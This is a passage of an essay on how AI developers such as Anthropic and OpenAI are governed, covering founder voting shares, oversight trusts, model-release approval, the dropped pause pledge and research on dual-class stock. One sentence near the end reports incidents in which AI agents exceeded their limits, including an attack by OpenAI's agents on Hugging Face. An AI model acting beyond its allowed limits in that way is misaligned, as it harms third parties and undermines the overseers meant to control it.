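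*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers guarded against the wrong people. They kept power away from ordinary stockholders but gave valuable equity to employees and technology suppliers, whom the paper calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary stockholder can sell her shares or complain, but employees and suppliers can cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computers.

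As start-ups without much cash, the companies had little choice but to pay for skilled researchers and computing power, both of which are scarce, with a share of their future profits. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is believed to have been credits for its cloud computing service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

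On this account, the drift at OpenAI happened before November 2023, and Altman's dismissal only revealed it. The board was far removed from the employees' daily work and the company's dependence on Microsoft, so it may have misjudged both. During the crisis, employees were waiting to sell some of their shares, while outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

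*Amoral Drift* admits that this reconstruction is speculative. The number of signatures on the employees' letter doesn't show why they signed. Money gave them a strong reason, but so did loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, and the wish not to be among the few left behind.

Slow drift is also harder to document than a crisis. If a board approves every product, an outsider cannot tell whether the directors have given in or the products are safe. This is a reason to be wary of Fried and Reiter's approach, which counts only public failures. A company whose guardians approved everything for ten years would appear on their list as a success for investors, and nobody would know whether the mission had suffered.

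The two worries may describe different stages of the same failure. OpenAI's directors seem to have had little influence over ordinary decisions, since they did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch. By the time they decided to act, dismissing the chief executive was perhaps the only strong measure they had left. Guardians who can regularly ask for a delay or more information, as OpenAI's safety committee now does, have less need to save their power for a single confrontation.

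### What formal power is worth when people can leave

Even when a charter gives guardians the power to make a decision, employees, suppliers and investors can leave afterwards. The guardians' power therefore depends in practice on how much those people would lose by leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had little to lose except their equity, which the crisis had put at risk anyway. Microsoft was offering them jobs with the same colleagues and the same leader, and it owned the computers they already used. If they had needed to find jobs at a dozen different companies, fewer of them might have signed the letter threatening to leave, and the directors would have had more time to make their case.

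The same reasoning applies to suppliers. A developer that depends on one cloud company needs that company's goodwill in any crisis, while a developer with several suppliers can carry on after losing one. Investors have less power once a company has listed its shares, because they can sell only to other investors and the company keeps the cash it has already raised. A falling share price would still make it harder to raise more cash and would reduce the value of the stock the company uses to pay its staff.

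Guardians are also more likely to succeed if their decision needs little cooperation. Replacing a chief executive requires a successor whom the staff will follow. Withholding a finished model mostly requires people to do nothing, and anyone who leaves in protest needs time, money and many chips to build another. But a refusal is only useful if nobody can get around it. When the Ben & Jerry's directors refused to renew their Israeli licensee's contract, Unilever sold the licensee the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel.

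Preparation matters for the same reason. A board that expects a fight can look for a successor in advance, find out which senior staff would support the board, and decide how much of its evidence it can publish. OpenAI's directors named two interim chief executives in three days, and the first signed the letter calling on the board to resign.

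## Who decides when safety costs money

An AI developer must decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to sell. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, employees assess the risk and the chief executive normally makes the decision. Anthropic's board and trust and OpenAI's Foundation can step in, though at different points. In 2026 both companies made decisions that lost them money or a lead over competitors, and outsiders can seldom tell who inside the company insisted on them.

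### How Anthropic approves a model

The main rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. Under this policy the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models it has released, as well as any it uses internally that pose significantly greater risks. Each report goes through four steps:

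1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any training or release that depends on it.
4. They send their decision, the report and their colleagues' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

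The board and the trustees therefore normally see the report after the executives have decided. The trustees also get regular briefings on training and test results, so a decision shouldn't surprise them. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two executives, and the officer presumably works for the chief executive.

Anthropic's procedure changes when executives argue that releasing a dangerous model would add little risk because other companies already sell similar ones. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a release, and they can use it without replacing any directors.

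An executive who admits that a model is dangerous but no worse than its rivals therefore needs more permission than one who concludes that it is safe. That gives executives a reason to conclude that the model is safe. They may also be the first to judge whether the argument about competitors played a major role, since the policy doesn't assign that task to anyone else. The veto exists only in a company policy, which the board can change without the trustees' agreement as long as it consults the trust first.

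Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewer needs their approval. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees almost everything that the company removes from the public version. The review partly makes up for the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. But the reviewer receives the report at about the same time as the trustees and has 30 days to comment, by which time Anthropic may already be selling the model.

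Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy itself has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

Outside stockholders would struggle to make negligent trustees do their job. They can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At the offer price, such a stake would cost about $62 billion, and nobody who first bought shares at the listing can qualify before November 2027.

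### Who has the final say?

The hacking model in the earlier example might not trigger the policy's stricter requirements. Anthropic has set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research, but not for breaking into computer networks. The company could still discuss hacking in a Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require it to.

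According to Sharma's summary, Anthropic's prospectus describes a less formal process. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee all this, but that doesn't mean it approves each release. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the approval right to the full board and doesn't mention the committee. The committee's mandate may allow it to halt a launch, but Sharma's account of the prospectus doesn't mention such a power.

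Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for the company to defer to its board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Delaware law lets the directors overrule the chief executive, but they have to learn of the problem in time and choose to address it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or his delegate decides.

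| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | Internal specialists, with the Frontier Red Team for hacking | Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates |
| Approval from outside management | Board and trust, if the argument depends heavily on competitors' models | Foundation's committee, on safety and security |
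| Stopping a release the chief executive wants | The board, by an ordinary vote | The Foundation's committee or the company's board |

Zico Kolter's committee at OpenAI would therefore have a direct say on the hacking model, but Anthropic's trustees would have a say only if executives cited competitors when seeking approval.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic made a promise it could keep on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

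Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

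The current policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on other companies. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a model that could replace all its research staff:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
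- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

The third situation is the one Anthropic feared when it wrote the new policy. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop in that situation. The new policy lets it continue, though the board and trust would have to approve if the decision relied heavily on the argument about competitors. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification does not commit it to pausing.

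This decision has the best public record of any that Anthropic made in 2026, because Slashdot reports that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The trust did not gain its board majority until April, but the directors it had already elected voted for the change, so there is no sign that the trust slowed it down.

Public benefit status would have protected the directors whichever way they voted. Their stated reason concerned risk to the world, but the same vote freed the company from a promise that might one day have cost it billions of dollars. Minutes might show how much each consideration mattered to the directors, but nobody has published them.

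### Refusing the military's terms

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the US Department of War's demand that it drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can make a supplier lose business with the military's other contractors. Anthropic went to court, and on 27 August a judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

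The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss for a principle. Amodei lists it among the company's costly choices, along with its delay of a model called Mythos and its support for California's AI safety law. He was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of Anthropic's actions included the dropped pledge and $500 billion of deals for computing power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost. But he thinks that in several of them other legitimate considerations compelled the company to act as it did, in ways not always obvious to the public.

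Public benefit status may have made the refusal easier to defend publicly, but Anthropic could also defend it on commercial grounds, since many of its employees and customers might have objected to the military's terms. There is no published account of the trust playing a part in the decision.

Anthropic's unusual voting terms could not have protected it from this kind of pressure either. Those terms help a board resist investors, but this pressure came from a government that was also a customer. The company defended itself with a lawsuit, which an ordinary corporation could also have brought.

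### Two models in September

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its answer to OpenAI's successful GPT-6 Astra. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish news report by Dagens PS, the company said in its launch announcement that its call for a slower pace was based largely on models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon. On this view, Anthropic did not need to delay Opus 5.5.

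The distinction is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a separate threshold for automated research, but it was also commercially convenient. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and therefore its revenue, and described steady, overlapping launches as part of staying at the frontier. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract that would keep them from switching if a competitor offered something better.

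Less than a week after that launch, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The decision probably lost OpenAI some customers. A month later, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. But OpenAI could still sell its main product, GPT-6 Astra.

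The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. Altman could have made it himself on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, or Kolter's committee could have forced it on him. Only if the committee forced it would the decision be evidence that the Foundation's control changed the outcome. Even if Altman decided alone, he may have known that the committee would block the release if he didn't.

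Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, because "everything happening with safety" made the timing ill-advised. *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, a magazine article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI had previously indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so the delay may have been less of another sacrifice than it seemed. The article calls Altman's remark "doubtless a cheeky dig" at Anthropic.

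### "We will not bend"

Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day of trading. In a message that day, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Hindustan Times reported.

Anthropic is more guarded about pacing in its prospectus. On thezvi's reading, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it considers the rest of Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop", that is, to use AI to build better AI. In June it had argued against pausing alone because, as quoted by Quartz, "whoever continues while others pause could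 inherit the lead".

The two positions are compatible for most releases. Anthropic can hold back any model that it thinks is unsafe or hasn't finished testing while it continues to develop others. The positions conflict when the company believes that its next model poses a serious risk and that a competitor will release something just as dangerous anyway. Amodei's statement rules out going ahead in that case, but the Responsible Scaling Policy allows it if the board and the trust approve and the company acknowledges that the risk is significant.

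Investors should therefore give more weight to the policy than to the speech, since the policy at least names the people who must approve an exception. Amodei's own essays are also closer to the policy than to the speech. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely.

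Anthropic's case for staying ahead also makes it harder to know when the company would slow down, because a director who accepts that case can almost always find a safety reason to release the next model. In its draft prospectus, the company argues that AI must become far more capable to be made safer, but warns that more capable models are more likely to behave dangerously, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. Amodei similarly writes that a leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, although being ahead also accelerates the field.

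Financial pressure alone would not force Anthropic to rush a launch. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving one. The listing raised about $79.4 billion, which would bring Anthropic's cash and short-term investments to roughly $211 billion if they had not otherwise changed since June. If its $895.4 billion of computing obligations fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $22 billion over 90 days and could pay that from its reserves even if its revenue stopped. Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the others.

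Falling behind rivals is the harder loss to bear, and the prospect of it affects how much the company spends on safety in ordinary times. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between that work, computing power and expensive staff. It gave no figure for the total. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. Keeping that share low does not require a vote.

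### A threshold crossed before the listing

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to keep its promises to delay. On 2 November, the company warned in an amendment to its prospectus that it might quickly reach its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. It said that none of its current models had crossed this threshold, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report. It also admitted that it had failed in the past to anticipate major increases in its pace of development.

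Eight days later, the company treated the threshold as met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* attributes the change to a reassessment of where the technology is heading, not necessarily to a recent discovery. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI itself plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

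The conditional promises to delay apply to models that cross this threshold, so they could now take effect, depending on how Anthropic views its competitors. It can proceed if it decides that it has no significant lead and that one competitor is careless. A Risk Report that covers such a model must also have an external review if it omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk.

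Anthropic announced the change nine days before its shares began trading, giving investors a reason to worry. The disclosure may reflect honesty, legal caution or both. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that a company limits its liability for fraud by disclosing its risks before a disaster.

### Why these cases cannot show cause

The refusal of the military's terms doesn't prove that Anthropic's structure works, and the dropped pledge doesn't prove that it fails, because the structure may not have caused either decision. Testing whether it did would require knowing what the same people would have done at an ordinary company, and a handful of decisions at two companies can't show that.

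The Class F share did not exist until November, so it cannot explain anything Anthropic did earlier in the year. A trust majority cannot explain what the company did in February, because the trust did not have one then. Only public benefit status was fully in place all year, and that status allows the company to be cautious but does not require it.

Other pressures were also strong. Since July, leading developers have disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After these incidents, almost any board would have wanted more testing, if only to avoid lawsuits. Employees also spoke out. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. The Department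 of War punished Anthropic for a restriction, but the White House later backed outside evaluators for the whole industry.

The companies' upcoming stock market listings gave them another reason to look careful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of September's warnings might be "PR and marketing", according to Dagens PS. When a promise pleases future stockholders, outsiders can learn little from it about whether the directors would keep it if those stockholders objected.

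Leaders of companies without the same structure made similar statements. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, although SpaceX has no public benefit purpose and no separate body that could hold him to it. The head of Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet is not a PBC either, took the same side. Statements are easy to make, so they are a weaker comparison than a delayed product would be. But if leaders under such different arrangements reach the same position in the same month, events probably explain it better than their charters do.

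Records of who proposed a delay, who opposed it and what the directors expected it to cost would be better evidence than further statements. The best evidence so far is Kolter's testimony about the two delays his committee requested.

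## Do founder votes protect the mission or the founders?

Too few safety decisions are on record to show whether founder control makes AI companies more careful. But lawyers and economists have studied founder control in other industries for decades, and their arguments and data suggest how founders tend to act once nobody can remove them.

### The argument for founder control

The argument that founder votes protect the mission assumes that investors will press an AI company to put profit before safety, that founders are more committed to the mission than investors are, and that extra votes let founders act on that commitment when investors object.

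Investors have reason to press for a risky release, since they share the revenue and bear little of the harm to strangers, but they sometimes ask for more caution than the founder wants. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported. The May 2026 vote on AI data oversight suggests that most of Meta's outside investors are less insistent than the activists.

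The evidence that founders care more is mixed. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It had also chosen not to develop image and video generators, which it thought would be commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. The critic also found no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop. The founders may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the case for giving them votes depends on their commitment staying firm.

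Extra votes protect a reckless founder as well as a careful one, so the argument that they protect the mission also depends on founders continuing to put the mission first once they no longer need anyone's approval.

### A founder with a vision

Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* offers the best theoretical defence of founder control. It argues that a founder may keep a large block of one company's stock, when she could spread her money and take less risk, simply because she wants to finish what she started. The usual explanation is that control lets her enrich herself at other stockholders' expense.

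Goshen and Hamdani's "Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision" defines such a vision as a founder's belief that her plan will earn more than the market rate. Outsiders often cannot check the plan, because revealing it would help competitors or because it rests on her experience and intuition. When a project runs late, investors cannot tell bad luck from incompetence, so they may reasonably shut it down shortly before it would have succeeded.

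Henry Ford is one of Goshen and Hamdani's examples. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars immediately, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually closed the firm. The investors who controlled his second company replaced him, renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third company, the Ford Motor Company. The story explains why founders want control, but it does not prove that they know best, because Cadillac also succeeded, as Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge.

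The theory suits AI safety in one respect. A safety team that discovers how a model can break into hospital networks cannot publish the details without helping attackers, so investors must largely take its word about the danger. A founder with control can delay the model's release without convincing investors.

But the vision that Goshen and Hamdani defend is a plan to make money, and every stockholder shares the proceeds in proportion to her stock. They distinguish it from pride, fame and political power, which only the founder enjoys. A delay that protects strangers and never pays for itself is not a vision in their sense. Investors who give up control in the hope of sharing a founder's success have not obviously agreed to pay for her conscience. (Anthropic has at least warned its investors that it might ask this of them.)

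Goshen and Hamdani also want control to stay tied to a large investment. They compare three kinds of company by how free the person in charge is to pursue a vision and by agency costs, the losses investors suffer when that person manages badly or serves herself. When stockholders are scattered, freedom and agency costs are both low. A founder who holds a majority of ordinary shares has a lot of freedom, but having her own money at stake restrains her. A founder with supervoting shares has the same freedom, but agency costs are high.

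They illustrate the last kind of company with a single share that has 51% of the votes and 10% of the profits. Anthropic's founders have almost the same split, with 50.1% of the votes through their Class F share and 9% to 10% of the company. Unlike the founder in the example, they can give away or sell nearly all their stock and keep the votes.

### Founders whom nobody can remove

The media company Viacom adopted two classes of stock in 1990, which let Sumner Redstone control it with a small stake. At the time he was among the most successful people in Hollywood, and investors had little reason to complain. By 2016 he was 93, and Viacom's former chief executive and a longtime director alleged in a lawsuit that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the company but could do nothing about it. A settlement that August left Redstone in control,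 and no court ever ruled on whether he was competent.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, use Viacom to argue that founder control gets worse over time. A founder's skill is worth most around the time of the listing. Later she grows older, or the business changes in ways that no longer suit her. Many founders also sell stock over the years, which widens the gap between their voting power and their ownership stake. A founder has little reason to give up control even if that would make the company much more valuable, because she would receive only a fraction of the gain and lose all the personal benefits of being in charge.

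AI changes so fast that a founder's technical judgment could be out of date within a few years, long before old age is a concern.

A second article by Bebchuk and Kastiel, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2018), explains why the size of the founder's stake matters. Most chief executives own little of their company but can lose their jobs. An owner with most of the shares is safe in her job but bears most of the losses from her mistakes. A founder with a small stake and a majority of the votes is also safe in her job, but bears only a small share of those losses.

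Suppose she owns a fraction α of the company and is considering a decision that would reduce its value by ΔV but bring her a private benefit worth B. The decision serves her interests if:

α × ΔV < B, or equivalently ΔV < B / α

Bebchuk and Kastiel work through a private benefit of $100 million. The table adds Anthropic's founders, treating the seven as one person.

| Who is in control | Share of the company | Largest loss worth causing for a $100 million benefit |
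|---|---|---|
| Founder with a quarter of the shares | 25% | $400 million |
| Founder with a twentieth | 5% | $2 billion |
| Anthropic's founders today | About 10% | About $1 billion |
| Anthropic's founders at the minimum for keeping their votes | About 0.2% | About $50 billion |

The cost to other stockholders grows faster as the founder's stake shrinks. When her stake falls from 30% to 25%, the largest loss she would cause rises by only $67 million, but when it falls from 10% to 5%, that loss doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion.

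Bebchuk and Kastiel count many things as private benefits. A founder may stay on as chief executive after she has stopped being good at the job, buy other companies to run something bigger, or refuse a generous takeover offer. She may also choose a strategy because it improves her reputation or "would move the world in a direction that [she] favors". By that last description, delaying a dangerous model to protect the public is also a private benefit.

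On this theory, founders with small stakes are more willing to sacrifice profit, whether for safety or for fame, a rivalry, or a mistaken idea about how to save the world. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes founders who pursue "a costly, fanciful vision" that increases their personal impact but exposes the company to excessive risk. At an AI developer, people who own no shares may bear part of that risk.

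### What the studies measured

Most research on unequal votes is about whether they make companies more or less valuable. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick collected data by hand on American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. They measured value with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and adjusted it for industry. Companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. The results were strongest where insiders held most of the votes but had a claim on less than half of the profits.

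Goshen and Hamdani note that insiders at the companies they studied held an average of 40% of the claim on profits. That is about four times the Anthropic founders' stake, so few companies in the study are like Anthropic.

Other researchers have studied how the value is lost. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie used the same sample and found that as the wedge widened, chief executives earned more and managers more often made acquisitions that destroyed value. Matthew Billett, Paul Hribar and Yixin Liu studied 111 American dual-class companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that those with a wider wedge had worse credit ratings and paid more to borrow. In a sample of East Asian and Western European companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the wedge was associated with a 14% to 18% larger interest margin on loans, according to Bebchuk and Kastiel.

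Two comparisons support the idea that the effects change with age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies from their listing and found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose that advantage over time. In his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock: The Case Against Corporate Royalty*, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies with and without a sunset. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent structures traded at a significant discount to the others.

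The newest figures are more favourable to founders. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Three years is too short to test the argument about ageing. The figures also measure only returns after listing, and investors who buy at the listing can earn good returns even if the company is worth less than it would be with equal votes.

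None of these studies assigned voting rights at random. Founders with outstanding businesses can demand extra votes that weaker founders would not get, which would make unequal votes look better than they are. The bias would be in the opposite direction if founders demand extra votes because they expect to need protection from investors, as some may.

Even a perfect study of company value would not settle whether founder votes make AI safer. Suppose one founder delays the hacking model from the earlier example for six months, and her company's value falls by 3%. A second founder releases a similar model immediately. Criminals use it to shut down hospitals, but few victims can prove which model was used, and her company's value rises by 3%. The second company would rank higher on Tobin's Q. A study of safety would have to compare delays, accidents and harm to outsiders, but there are too few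 frontier developers to do this statistically.

The research does offer some evidence about founders' competence. If founders who answer to nobody make worse acquisitions, they may also make worse decisions about safety testing. This is only a reason to worry, because a founder might waste money on acquisitions and still be scrupulous about safety.

### Directors who can justify anything

Ordinary stockholders can judge a board partly by the company's returns. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, law professors at Harvard, argue that directors who must serve several groups can defend almost any decision as good for one of them, which makes the directors less accountable to all of them. They also warn that companies' promises to look after the public can weaken demand for laws that would protect it.

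Anthropic's stated purpose gives its directors wide discretion. They could release the hacking model because sales pay for safety research, or delay it because criminals might use it. Either decision could serve "the long term benefit of humanity", and directors could defend a bad choice by citing the interest it favoured.

Directors of an ordinary corporation have much of the same freedom, but their stockholders can vote them out without proving anything in court. Founder votes take that remedy away, so vague duties and founder votes together weaken accountability more than either does alone.

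Anthropic's trust is supposed to replace the check on directors that stockholders have lost, since the trustees can remove directors without proving a breach of duty. But the trustees apply the same broad purpose as the board, and anyone judging how well they have applied it has no clearer standard than the board does.

### Who could stop Anthropic's founders?

Suppose four founders lose interest in safety and want to sell Anthropic to a buyer who will close its testing programme. They could win the stockholder vote, but the board would have to approve the merger first. The Straits Times, citing the draft prospectus, reports that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one director still to be named would hold the three seats that the founders' share helps fill. That apparently leaves the trust's four seats to Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, none of whom works for Anthropic.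 If so, the trust's directors could refuse the sale, or dismiss Dario Amodei, without his sister Daniela's vote.

The founders would then have to overrule the trust and, on one reading of the prospectus, get enough employees to join them. A sudden sale, or an amendment removing the public benefit from the charter, would therefore face real obstacles inside the company.

Gradual abandonment would be harder to stop. If the chief executive shortened the tests a little with each release, no vote would take place. The trustees would have to notice the change themselves, with help from staff who might fear for their jobs.

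Stockholders could challenge the founders' votes in court. In May 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery argued that controlling stockholders have long owed fiduciary duties when they vote, according to *Controlling Stockholders* (2026). He was replying to Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who think recent rulings on controllers departed from the court's historical approach. If Laster is right, the founders might have to defend how they vote the Class F share. But fiduciary duties protect the company and its stockholders. If the founders abandoned the mission by approving a sale at twice the market price, stockholders would find it hard to show that they had been wronged, because the sale would make them richer.

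According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Dual Class Dilemma*, courts also rarely hold founders and other dual-class controllers to account for wasteful decisions, because a board with a disinterested and independent majority usually protects them. The post cites a deal at Uber, whose directors did not look into what the company's own due diligence had found about the theft of Google's intellectual property. Uber later gave Google $245 million in stock to settle the resulting claims.

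Delaware has since relaxed its limits on controllers further. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) expect this to bring controllers substantial private benefits and to cost public investors even more. They write on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also places weak constraints on controllers. Commenting on the paper, Fisch (2026) agreed that controlled companies are becoming more important in the United States.

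Founders who remain sincere could be dangerous in a different way. Suppose Anthropic's founders become convinced that a careless rival is about to automate AI research, and decide that humanity's best hope is for Anthropic to do it first, even though its own testing is only half finished. They would be following the mission as they understood it.

The trust's directors could still stop them by four votes to three. But the directors would hear the case for going ahead from the people whose expertise they rely on, and it would appeal to the trust's own purpose. Many employees might agree with the founders. Alarmed investors could not outvote them, and the law's safe harbour would probably defeat a lawsuit. The people at risk could not bring such a suit. If the directors did not stop the founders, only a government could intervene, and only if it had the legal power and found out in time.

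Musk and Zuckerberg would not even have a trust to persuade.

### The objections to Anthropic's listing, and the replies

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. The fund managers Vanguard and Fidelity and California's two biggest public pension funds, CalPERS and CalSTRS, have adopted guidelines against them. According to Bebchuk and Kastiel, the Council of Institutional Investors, which objected to SpaceX's terms, has called dual-class stock "fundamentally flawed as a long-term capital model". The Guardrails Alliance called Anthropic's listing a "power grab".

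Such objections rarely stop investors from buying. Google's success after its 2004 listing showed founders that the market would accept unequal votes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). Lichtenberg observes that the companies most investors want to own are especially likely to use unequal votes. Buyers of Anthropic's stock knew the terms and could have declined, but their consent does not answer the concern about safety, because the people its models might harm had no such choice.

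One reply to the critics is that Anthropic divides the founders' power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated it in Musk. A group can catch one person's mistake, but seven people who founded a company on a shared view of AI might well all make the same mistake.

According to The Straits Times's account of the draft prospectus, founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many shares, die or are removed for "cause". If so, a founder who resigned in protest over safety would give up her vote and leave the decision to the colleagues she disagreed with.

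A second reply is that a separate trust elects most of the directors. This was open to doubt in the spring of 2026. After the trust's April appointment, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether it really elected a majority and answered, "Kinda." The reply is stronger now that both Amodeis sit in seats the trust does not fill.

But the more the trust does to protect the mission, the less clear it is why the founders need votes of their own. Even without the Class F share, investors could elect only three of the seven directors, and the trust's four directors could refuse a merger. The share gives the founders control of those three seats, a veto over mergers and other matters stockholders vote on, and a part in overruling the trust.

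The founders' power to end the trust could serve the mission or defeat it. Founders are probably less likely than investors, who used to hold this power, to end the trust for money. But the founders are also the people the trust's directors supervise.

A third reply is that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which makes greed an unlikely motive. At the offer price each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion, and another billion would make little difference to how any of them lives. But the founders can keep their votes when they give away stock, and people value control for reasons other than money. They may enjoy the influence, or be sure that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. The pledge also reduces the founders' stake, which weakens the financial discipline that Bebchuk and Kastiel think a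 controller needs.

### Sunsets, duties, audits and laws

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The proposed remedies differ mainly in who is trusted to decide.

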